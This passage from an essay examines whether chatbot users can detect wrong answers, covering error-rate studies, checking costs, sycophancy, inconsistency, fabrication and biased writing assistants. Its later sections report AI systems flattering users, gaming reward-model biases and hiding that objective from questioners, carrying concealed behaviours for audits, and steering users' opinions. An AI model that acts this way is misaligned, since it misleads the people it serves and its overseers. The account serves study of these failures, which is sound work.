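A biopsy can show whether a program has classified a mole correctly, but doctors order biopsies mainly for moles that look suspicious. If the program labels a cancerous mole as harmless, the doctor may send the patient home without a biopsy because nothing seems wrong, and nobody discovers the error until the cancer has grown. Similarly, chatbot users probably look up the answers that surprise them and accept the ones that sound right.

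"Verifiable" also doesn't specify who can verify an output or how much money or effort that takes, and users differ in what they can check. A biopsy could test a phone app's verdict on a mole, but a person using the app at home can't perform one.

### Four everyday requests

A film suggestion is an experience good, and it is the best case for premise 3. Most viewers know within an hour whether they like a film, so they can recognise a bad suggestion. But the suggestion is also one of Robbins's ideals, since a viewer who enjoys it can't tell whether another film would have been better. If a streaming service favoured the films that cost it least to show, its customers would see a lot of decent films and never learn which better ones they had missed.

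Whether a user can check a translation depends on its direction. A tourist who translates a menu and orders what seems to be chicken can check when the food arrives. But a tenant who doesn't read Polish can't check a note that a chatbot wrote in Polish to apologise to a neighbour for a noisy party. The neighbour would probably look puzzled if the note were gibberish. If it were only a little rude, though, the neighbour might respond coldly, and the tenant would assume that the neighbour was still cross about the party. Having the same chatbot translate the note back into English doesn't count as a check, since it relies on the system that produced the note.

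Readers can check a news summary against the article before repeating anything in it, so the summary looks like a search good, something whose quality people can judge before they buy or use it. But checking takes at least as long as reading the article, which uses up the time the summary was supposed to save.

In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, the science writer and researcher Sam Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a study he had written with a colleague. Claude answered that the study had proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study analysed poems about environmental change by two community groups. It did not measure memory and contained no such figure. He writes that he caught the error only because the paper was his.

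Nutrition advice is often a credence good, meaning that people can't reliably judge its quality even after using it. A tired person who follows a chatbot's advice to take magnesium may feel better a month later, but the cause could be the tablets, longer days or a quieter time at work. One person can't run a trial on themselves, and some effects of a diet take decades to appear. The person may well recommend the advice to friends even if it was useless.

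Premise 3 therefore holds best for requests about taste, where the user is the judge. It holds poorly for many requests about facts, which matters because "asking" made up about half of the ChatGPT messages that Chatterji and colleagues studied.

### How often everyday answers are wrong

If wrong answers were very rare, it would matter less that users miss them. Published error rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things as errors.

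*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), the BBC and other public broadcasters, found that 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news had at least one significant problem of any kind. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The figure has circulated widely since October 2025, and the technology site Futurism mistakenly presents it as the share of wrong answers. Journalism.co.uk's *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* gives a more useful breakdown, in which 31% of answers had serious problems with their sources and 20% had major errors of accuracy. An answer that credits the wrong newspaper can still be true. The systems were also improving. The EBU reports that the share of the BBC's own sample with significant problems fell from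 51% to 37% between an earlier BBC study and this one.

A more recent test gives better results at first sight. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that researchers put 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories to six chatbots in February 2026. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%. The other three chatbots were GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the older GPT-4o-mini.

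But few people give a chatbot four options to choose from. When the researchers removed the options, accuracy fell by 16 or 17 percentage points, which would leave even the best of these systems wrong roughly one time in five. Accuracy also varied by region, averaging 79.3% for questions based on the BBC's Hindi service but at least 88.9% for each of the other five regions.

Over four days, the researchers also tested versions of the US and Canada questions that contained one small false detail, such as a name a user might misremember. Grok 4 still got 70% right, but GPT-5 got only 19%. This weakens premise 3, because a user who starts with a mistaken belief will find it hard to notice that the answer repeats it.

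The results for money questions look much worse. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports a study by Saturn, a British technology firm that sells to financial advisers. Saturn put 121 questions to versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, five times each. The 17 current models passed only 43% of the time on average, and 54% on the easiest questions. Claude Opus 5, a paid model, did best with 61%. Among free models, ChatGPT-5.6 Luna passed 44% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 18%.

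Saturn's customers compete with chatbots, so it has an interest in these results. It also marked strictly, failing any answer that lacked a required figure, rule, warning or deadline. More than half of the failures were due to incompleteness. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of failures, or three to four in every hundred answers, which is much less alarming than the overall failure rate of 57%.

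Omissions are especially hard for users to find. If a chatbot explains how to move a pension but leaves out a deadline, the user can check every sentence and find them all true. To notice the omission, they would already have to know what a complete answer contains. They eventually discover it, but only after the deadline has passed.

An audit of chatbots' health answers, published in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, is harder to apply to everyday use because the researchers used adversarial prompts, worded to draw out bad advice, and tested models that companies have since replaced. It is better evidence about how chatbots handle leading questions than about how often an ordinary question gets a wrong answer today.

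### When a check is worth making

Users who can't see an error can still go looking for one. Whether they should depends on the same kind of calculation as whether to read an explanation. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check averts the loss if it is, *L* the size of the loss, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose *p* is 0.08, the upper end of the 5–8% error rate that the five strongest systems in the Stanford audit had outside Hindi. Illingworth estimates that it takes about two minutes to open a source and check a figure, which costs £0.40 if an hour of the user's time is worth £12. Suppose also that a wrong answer costs £5 and that a check averts the loss nine times out of ten. A check then saves an average of 0.08 × 0.9 × £5, or £0.36, which is slightly less than it costs, so the user is right not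 to check.

Over 1,000 such answers a year, this sensible user acts on 80 wrong ones and loses £400. Checking everything would be worse, because the checks would cost £400 and the eight errors that slipped through would cost another £40. The losses aren't due to laziness. The user has no better option as long as every answer looks equally likely to be right. (The chatbot may still be well worth using, since 1,000 answers could easily save more than £400 worth of time.)

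Improving the chatbot can even increase the number of errors that people act on. Illingworth writes that the trouble with fewer mistakes is that people stop looking for them. If *p* were 0.10, a check would save £0.45 on average, so the user would check everything and only 10 of 100 wrong answers would get through. When *p* falls to 0.08, the user reasonably stops checking, and all 80 wrong answers get through. The user is still better off, since the yearly cost falls from £450 to £400, but no longer collects the evidence that would show whether the chatbot was getting worse.

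Users also need to know what values to put into the formula. The previous sections showed how easily they can misjudge *L*, and they can't learn *p* from experience if errors stay hidden. The chance that a check works, *d*, is hard to estimate too. In one case from the Stanford HAI audit, a chatbot was asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article put it at 7%, but the chatbot answered 10% after finding an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%. A user who checked by searching in English might well find the same site and become more confident in the wrong figure.

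Surveys suggest that many people rarely look at the sources of AI answers. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, a comment article in the trade magazine Press Gazette, notes that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports a much lower figure from the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of news habits. Only 4% of respondents said they always or often clicked from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. But the 4% understates how many chatbot users click through, because it is a share of everyone surveyed, and only about a tenth of people use chatbots for news in a given week.

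### Checks that cost almost nothing

Three experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, suggest that people often skip even easy checks, not just those that aren't worth the trouble.

Shaw and Nave used seven puzzles in which a tempting answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Finding the mistake takes a few seconds of addition and doesn't require a second source.

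In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short, confident rationale. People opened the chat for slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted the chatbot's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

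The second figure covers only the puzzles for which someone with access to the chatbot opened it and got a wrong answer, though Futurism reports it as if it described all 359 participants. In cases where the chatbot would be wrong, people opened it 52.8% of the time, so they adopted its wrong answer in about 42% of all such cases.

Even this overstates how much the chatbot misled them, because many people would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. Those who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% right when it wasn't. Bad advice therefore lowered their scores by about 14 percentage points, and good advice raised them by about 25. Since roughly half the advice was bad, they did slightly better on average than people working alone, although almost no one would keep using a chatbot they knew was wrong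 half the time.

The participants didn't seem to know it. Those with the chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it, and their confidence did not fall reliably as the number of wrong answers rose. This is fairly direct evidence against premise 3, because the chatbot performed terribly and most users apparently didn't discover this, though they could have by doing a little arithmetic.

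A defender of the premise could reply that the participants had nothing to lose, and Shaw and Nave's third experiment partly supports this. Shaw and Nave gave some people 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they were right. These people rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% for those who got neither money nor feedback. So people can be more careful when they have a reason. But the group with money and feedback still got only 45.5% right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle they had to solve alone.

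The design doesn't separate the effect of the money on the improvement from the effect of the feedback. The difference matters for ordinary users, who may have the equivalent of 20 cents at stake in an answer but are seldom told whether it was right. Money alone doesn't seem to remove a related effect. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice are less willing to admit that they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid for accuracy.

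Shaw and Nave acknowledge that a laboratory and one kind of puzzle may not represent everyday life. Their puzzles are also designed to mislead, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people find most tempting. Far fewer people would have believed a chatbot that said the ball cost $40. But the puzzles were also much easier to check than most questions about pensions or diets.

### Marking the doubtful answers

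The user who loses £400 a year needs a way to tell which answers are worth a two-minute check. Suppose a signal marks 100 of the 1,000 answers, and these contain 60 of the 80 errors. Checking a marked answer saves an average of 0.6 × 0.9 × £5, or £2.70, well above the £0.40 cost of the check. Checking an unmarked answer saves only about £0.10, so the user should check only the marked ones.

| What the user checks | Cost of checks | Cost of remaining errors | Total per year |
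|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £0 | £400 | £400 |
| Everything | £400 | £40 | £440 |
| The 100 marked answers | £40 | £130 | £170 |

The signal saves this person £230 a year without making the chatbot more accurate. Even a user who ignored half the marks at random would pay only £285.

Users now mostly have to judge an answer by how it sounds, which is a poor guide. Randall reports that Saturn found wrong financial answers as fluent and authoritative in tone as right ones. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured the problem in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) by comparing people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own. They call the difference the *calibration gap*. They also measured a *discrimination gap*, the difference between how well people and models can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

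People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the explanations that models normally give. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the wording to match the model's confidence, both of these gaps between people's confidence and the models' accuracy narrowed. In a summary from UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers describes the problem as "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

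A signal of this kind doesn't require anyone to understand the network. Simple arithmetic turns the model's scores for possible next tokens into probabilities. If a model answering a multiple-choice question gives option B a probability of 0.55, the developers can treat the answer as doubtful without knowing why the probability is low. Someone without access to the scores can ask the same question five times in separate conversations and see whether the answers agree.

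The signal must be well calibrated and also separate good answers from bad ones. A chatbot that is right 92% of the time and attaches "92% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures don't help the user decide what to check. In the example, the signal would have to assign about 40% confidence to the marked answers and 98% to the others.

Users also cannot get this information just by asking the chatbot how sure it is. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a Carnegie Mellon University article by Bittel, describes a study in which researchers asked people and four language models to predict how well they would do at tasks such as trivia and forecasting American football results. Both tended to be overconfident, but people can at least reveal doubt in other ways, such as a long pause before answering.

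Shaw and Nave similarly think that complete transparency may be unrealistic or unnecessary, and that it may help to indicate whether an answer is uncertain or rests on a source. That seems right for the person with 1,000 questions. An accurate mark beside 100 answers would be worth £230, while a full account of how the network produced each answer would take far longer to read than the answer would take to check.

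Opacity to experts is still a problem for anyone who wants to build such a signal. If the training text repeats a mistake often enough, the model may give the wrong answer a very high score and repeat it all five times. Developers can measure how well the signal works on the questions they test, but they can't be sure it works equally well on questions about by-laws. This is the generality problem applied to the model's confidence instead of its accuracy. Some understanding of the network might reveal where the signal is likely to fail, though testing it on more questions about by-laws might too.

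Omissions are even harder to detect. If the answer about the pension leaves out a deadline but every sentence in it is true, the model's confidence in each sentence can be justified, and nothing alerts the user to the omission.

### The air-quality rating of 2018

In an early example, Google showed an air-quality forecast during California's wildfires that contradicted several other models, and people had little reason to check it. The forecast came from BreezoMeter, a company that Google later bought.

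Rudin presents this as a failure of a proprietary black box, but the model may also have been too complicated for anyone to understand. She doesn't report what caused the error, so it's unclear whether secrecy, complexity or something else was to blame.

If the model was missing data from a monitoring station near the fires, secrecy is more likely to blame. An air-quality scientist with a list of the model's inputs could have spotted the gap without understanding how the model combined them. If the model underrated heavy smoke because it had learned from years with little of it, publishing the weights might not have helped anyone, and the model's scale would be more to blame. Inadequate testing could be to blame in either case, since the company could have compared its ratings with other sources before people relied on them.

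So the case is good evidence that a free everyday service can give dangerous information without its users noticing, but weak evidence that they needed a model they could understand. A runner could have compared the rating with another source in about a minute, and the possible loss was large, so by the rule the check was well worth making. But the runner had probably seen the same rating be right on dozens of clear days, and nothing on the screen suggested that this day was different. A note that other models gave different results would have been enough, and Google could have added it without knowing anything about how BreezoMeter's model worked.

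## Hidden failures, and whether opacity is to blame for them

The runner could have learned about the smoke by comparing one rating with another. That check doesn't help when each answer looks fine and the fault is a pattern across many answers. Suppose two flatmates argue about the washing-up, and each privately asks the same chatbot who was right. It sides with whoever is asking. Either reply might be fair, so neither flatmate has a reason to doubt it. Only someone who read both would see the problem.

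A hidden failure is an error or systematic slant that the affected user does not notice in normal use. Researchers have documented at least three kinds that even a careful user could miss. Chatbots agree with people too readily, answer the same question differently from one time to the next, and can suggest wording that favours one opinion. Opacity is to blame for these failures only if someone who understood the network would have foreseen, caught or repaired them sooner.

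### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user instead of giving accurate answers or good advice. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and withdrew a few days later. VentureBeat (2025) reports that ChatGPT began to praise almost any idea, including delusional and destructive ones. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse.

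OpenAI has explained how this could happen. In the last stage of training, the model writes replies to many prompts, and the developers score each reply using several "reward signals", such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

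A small change in the balance between the main signal and user approval can make a model flatter people, even if nobody decided that it should. In an invented example, an honest reply to a bad business plan scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. Lowering that share to 60% puts the flattering reply ahead, 7.2 to 6.8.

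OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The model did well on fixed sets of questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and general chat, and users in a small trial also seemed to like it. But the trial relied on user approval, much as the new training signal did, so it was a poor way to detect sycophancy. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while.

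Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because users' reactions were good, and later said this was "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it was clear something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who found it concerning that OpenAI had released a model with goals so different from the ones the company wanted. OpenAI's guidelines for its models have a section against sycophancy.

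The update was crude enough for users to notice and complain. Milder sycophancy is harder to see, and it didn't end with the withdrawal.

### What agreement does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 widely used models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. On about 3,000 requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time. The models' average was 48% higher, which appears from the paper's chart to mean 48 percentage points, or a rate of about 87%. On 2,000 Reddit posts in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

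The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes one of the cases. Someone had left their rubbish hanging from a tree in a park that had no bins, and asked if this was wrong. The top human reply explained that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o replied that it was not wrong, called the person's intention to clean up "commendable", and blamed the park.

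That reply is plainly too kind, but most such replies are harder to judge. In a preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) note that neither users nor developers can easily assess this kind of sycophancy from a single query, because personal questions often have no correct answer to compare the reply with. A chatbot that tells nearly nine people in ten that they did nothing wrong is probably too kind overall, even though it may be right about any one of them.

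Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people. In the most realistic of their three experiments, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own life and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to endorse what some people had done and to disapprove of what others had done. On a seven-point scale, people who got the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many participants described the agreeable chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

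This is evidence against premise 3 of the argument for tolerating opacity, that people notice poor performance and switch to another system. If people prefer the worse advice, they may switch to the system that gives it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found something similar with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. When the researchers repeatedly challenged the answers, the version told to put accuracy first got 81.9% of questions right, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions. Yet people found the more accurate version less respectful and less satisfying to talk to.

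It is less certain that sycophancy leaves people worse off than having no chatbot. Cheng and colleagues compared an endorsing chatbot with a disapproving one and had no neutral group, so the disapproving chatbot may have caused part of the gap by making people more apologetic. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included a group who didn't use AI. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that included dividing money and forecasting share prices. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot.

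The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's first leaning than against it. But on average it moved people away from that leaning, so people who started on opposite sides ended up closer together than those who decided alone. On questions with correct answers, it made people slightly more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82.3% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

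Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even a flattering reply often mentions something the person had not considered. When they made the chatbot more sycophantic, it did less to bring people together. This suggests that a less sycophantic chatbot might have helped more, though they did not test one. So people may be better off with a sycophantic chatbot than with none, but worse off than with a more candid one. Dividing money with a stranger is also quite unlike a quarrel with a sister, where the person asking badly wants to hear that they were right.

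Two other results suggest modest effects. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in how often people changed their minds on policy questions after talking to the four versions, but with only about 50 people per version, they could easily have missed a moderate effect. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic chatbot showed a smaller gap between how inclined they were to ask AI for advice and how inclined they were to ask friends and family than those who used a neutral one. The difference was about a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

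### Ten answers to the same question

A chatbot can also contradict itself, but a user who asks a question once sees only one of its answers. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from marketing and management research was true. They put each question ten times in identical words, first to GPT-3.5 in 2024 and then to GPT-5 mini in 2025, and compared the answers with the research findings. HealthDay (2026) quoted Cicek as saying that there were several cases with "five true, five false".

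GPT-5 mini was right all ten times on 72.9% of the hypotheses, wrong all ten times on 13.9%, and inconsistent on only the remaining 13.2%. Cicek and colleagues correctly conclude that more than a quarter of cases had at least one wrong answer, but that figure is easy to misread as a rate of inconsistency because it includes the hypotheses the model got wrong every time.

This limits what a user can learn by asking again. About 20% of all the answers were wrong, and 13.9 percentage points of that came from hypotheses the model got wrong every time. Someone who asked ten times and distrusted every mixed result would therefore catch at most three in ten of the wrong answers. The rest would seem more reliable than before, because the model had given the same answer each time.

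HealthDay also reports that ChatGPT's accuracy was only about 60% better than random guessing. The paper's 60% is actually the share of the gap between guessing (50%) and a perfect score that the model closed: (80 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.6. But random guessing isn't a very useful comparison here, because most of the hypotheses were true. GPT-5 mini was right only 16.4% of the time when the research had *not* supported a hypothesis, so its overall accuracy could reach 80% only if at least 76% of the hypotheses were true. Answering "true" every time would therefore have scored at least 76%, with no contradictions between answers.

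The model's greater weakness in this test was a bias toward answering yes, which resembles sycophancy more than instability. The test also used a small model from 2025 and asked it to predict research findings, which is harder than answering most everyday questions. The test is evidence that identical questions can get opposite answers, but weaker evidence of how often this happens to someone asking about train times today.

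### Suggestions that favour one side

Writing assistants that complete people's sentences can have a slant that no single sentence reveals. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which 1,506 people were asked to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others saw suggestions from a version of GPT-3 that the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side, and could accept them word by word.

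At first, the suggestions followed the writer's own opinion whenever the writer argued strongly for it. Jakesch and colleagues therefore inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to bring the suggestions back to the chosen side. The posts shifted towards that side, as did the writers' answers in a later survey. The researchers used a strong slant to see what was possible, so their results don't show how much an ordinary product influences people.

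In March 2026, Williams-Ceci and colleagues published the main follow-up, a pair of experiments with 2,582 people. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing in schools and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Mor Naaman, an information scientist who worked on both studies, says in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that few people realise chatbots are pushing them to think a certain way. Warning people about the slant, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift.

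The writers understandably didn't notice the slant, because a sentence like "Social media helps people keep in touch" is reasonable, and accepting it is not a mistake. The slant lies partly in what the assistant doesn't suggest. To detect it, a writer would have to compare many suggestions or see what the assistant offered someone who started with the opposite view.

### Faults that better testing could have caught

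OpenAI didn't need to understand GPT-4o's weights to withdraw the April update. Users complained about what the model wrote, and the company restored the previous version. It could also have caught the fault before release by examining outputs. A tester could describe the same quarrel from both sides, as the two flatmates did, and count how often the model agrees with both. Researchers already use such tests, and OpenAI said after the withdrawal that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

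Understanding the network might have helped too. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues, describes how to find a direction in a network's activity that corresponds to sycophancy. The researchers had a model answer the same questions with and without instructions to flatter, averaged its internal states in each case and subtracted one average from the other. By measuring how far a set of training examples lay in the resulting direction, they could predict, before training, how much more sycophantic those examples would make the model. Their models were much smaller than GPT-4o, and OpenAI's update involved reward signals as well as examples, so it is unclear whether the method would have worked there.

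OpenAI's explanation of the fault also shows the effects of opacity. Its engineers knew exactly what they had changed but couldn't say what effect each change had. Each had looked beneficial by itself, and the company's "early assessment" was that each *may* have played a part.

Opacity probably contributed to the fault, but the update reached the public mainly because OpenAI had no test for a problem it already knew about and gave users' approval more weight than its own testers' doubts. It could have corrected both mistakes without any advance in interpretability.

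Opacity is even less to blame for the milder sycophancy that remains, because companies know about it and tolerate it. Researchers have measured it in every major company's models. Cheng and colleagues think companies have little reason to reduce it because people like it. Conlon and Schwardmann are more hopeful, since participants in their experiment found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

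Most inconsistency also has a known cause, which is that a chatbot picks its words partly at random. If "true" has a probability of 0.55 and "false" 0.45, asking the same question ten times will usually produce both answers. Developers could make the program always pick the likelier word, but then it would answer "true" all ten times, and users couldn't tell from the answers that "false" was nearly as likely.

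Some variation remains even when the program always picks the most likely token. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab traced this to servers processing several users' requests together, which slightly changes the rounding in the arithmetic. When they asked a model the same question 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness, it gave 80 different replies. They then rewrote the relevant calculations, a repair to ordinary software that didn't require interpreting the model's weights, and all 1,000 replies were identical.

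Developers can mark an answer as doubtful even if nobody knows why the network gives "true" a probability of 0.55 rather than 0.95 for a particular hypothesis.

### Where fabricated answers come from

It is harder to say how far opacity is to blame when a chatbot makes something up, as one did when it told Illingworth that his study had found a 27% gain in memory. Two research groups published influential explanations of such answers in 2025. Only one of the groups looked inside a network, and it traced the errors to activity there.

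*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives a statistical explanation. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays, so a model can only know it from its training text. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear just once, a model that has only learned to predict text should be expected to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. If many birthdays appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all, so the number seen once can be used to estimate the number never seen.

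Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases, but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of a date therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. Developers who choose models by their test scores will end up with models that guess.

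Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how sure it must be and penalising mistakes accordingly. Let *t* be the required confidence. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points. A model with a chance *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

from answering, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a mistake costs three points. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it does better to decline.

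OpenAI's post about the paper shows how much guessing can matter. On a set of short factual questions, the company's o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time, was right 24% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time, was right 22% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time. The older model scores slightly higher on correct answers alone, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong ones.

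In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using the graph technique of Ameisen and colleagues. They found internal features, or patterns of activity, that make the model say it can't answer. These are active by default, but features that respond to familiar names suppress them, so the model says basketball when someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays. When someone asks about "Michael Batkin", a name the researchers made up, the model declines.

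The researchers then artificially activated the features for familiar names during the question about Batkin, and the model claimed that he played chess. They think some ordinary fabrications happen the same way. When they asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model didn't have the answer.

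These two explanations are compatible. Kalai and colleagues explain why a model can be expected to invent a certain share of its answers, and Lindsey and colleagues explain how it came to invent a particular answer. The statistical explanation seems to be enough for the general problem. It identifies a cause and a remedy, and someone could apply the remedy without knowing that models have any feature for familiar names. Chatbots therefore make things up mostly for reasons other than opacity.

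Opacity does more to explain why developers have difficulty telling *which* answers are invented. A program that monitored these features might flag the answer about Karpathy because the model had registered a familiar name but retrieved no paper. This is only a possibility so far, since the researchers studied one fairly small model and their technique fails on most prompts. The model's probabilities might also have shown that the answer was doubtful, without any need to interpret its features.

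### A hidden taste for chocolate

In the experiments on writing assistants, the researchers knew what caused the slant because they had written the hidden instruction themselves. Anyone who read it would have understood what the assistant was doing. A company that did the same would be guilty of secrecy, which is a kind of opacity to users but not to experts.

A model may also acquire a slant by accident. Jakesch and colleagues point out that its opinions may then be opaque even to its developers. Developers can look for a slant on the death penalty by asking the model hundreds of balanced questions about it, but they can only test topics they think of. A slant in favour of one brand of hiking boot could go unnoticed for years.

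*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, describes an experiment on this problem. Developers often use a second network, called a reward model, to score replies during training. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on invented documents about supposed biases in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. With further training, the language model learned to fit its replies to these biases, even adding chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong, and not to admit this when asked.

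The researchers then gave the model to four teams who knew that something was wrong with it but not what. Three teams could examine the network's internals and its training data, and all of them found the hidden objective within three days. The fourth could only talk to the model, as an ordinary user would, and did not find it.

Someone who asked this model for a recipe would probably notice chocolate in a soup but not in a cake or a chilli. Even a suspicious user who collected a hundred recipes would learn only how the model writes recipes. The model had dozens of such habits in unrelated areas, and discovering what they had in common made it much easier to find them all.

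This is the best evidence that opacity can keep a failure hidden, but it has weaknesses. Only one team worked without access to the internals, and it may have failed because it was unlucky or less skilled. The successful teams also had the training data, which included documents describing the preferences the model had learned. Someone might have found those documents with a good search engine, without understanding the network. The researchers planted the fault deliberately, so the experiment can't show how often similar faults arise by accident.

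*AuditBench* (2026), a later and larger test, gives less support to looking inside the network. It has an AI agent use various tools to investigate 56 models with hidden behaviours that they don't admit to. Tools for reading the network's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that let it ask the model a wide variety of questions. Because the available tools provide so little understanding of the network, this result doesn't show that such understanding is useless. It does suggest that developers looking for hidden slants may currently gain more from better questions than from better tools for reading the internals.

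Opacity seems most to blame for slants that nobody suspects. If developers know what they are looking for, as with flattery or made-up birthdays, they can test for it and count the results. If they don't, understanding how the network works could tell them what to test for, and nothing else is sure to. It is hard to say how common these unsuspected slants are, because the failures people have documented are mostly ones that testing could reveal.

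### People have hidden biases too

An obvious objection is that these failures are not special to neural networks. Friends take each other's side in quarrels. A newspaper can favour one party for decades while every article is accurate, and a shop assistant may not know why he recommends the boots he does. Nobody can inspect their reasoning directly, but hardly anyone thinks this is a good reason to stop relying on them.

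Some of the evidence supports this objection. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave people identical replies but told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Agreeable replies made people feel more in the right and less willing to apologise, to about the same extent whichever they were told. So flattery from a friend may do as much harm as flattery from an AI. Also, the 39% rate at which humans endorsed people's actions comes from strangers on Reddit and professional advice columnists, and friends might well be more indulgent.

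The usual reply is that no friend advises as many people as a chatbot does. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that a single default personality couldn't suit them all. If different friends' biases are independent, they largely cancel out across a population, but a model's users are all exposed to the same bias.

A small slant shared by many users can matter even if it does little harm to any one of them. Suppose a country is split 51 to 49 on some question, everyone uses the same writing assistant, and it changes the minds of one in fifty people on the larger side. That side then has 49.98% and loses the vote. Each person who switched might sincerely say that they had thought about it and come to a different view.

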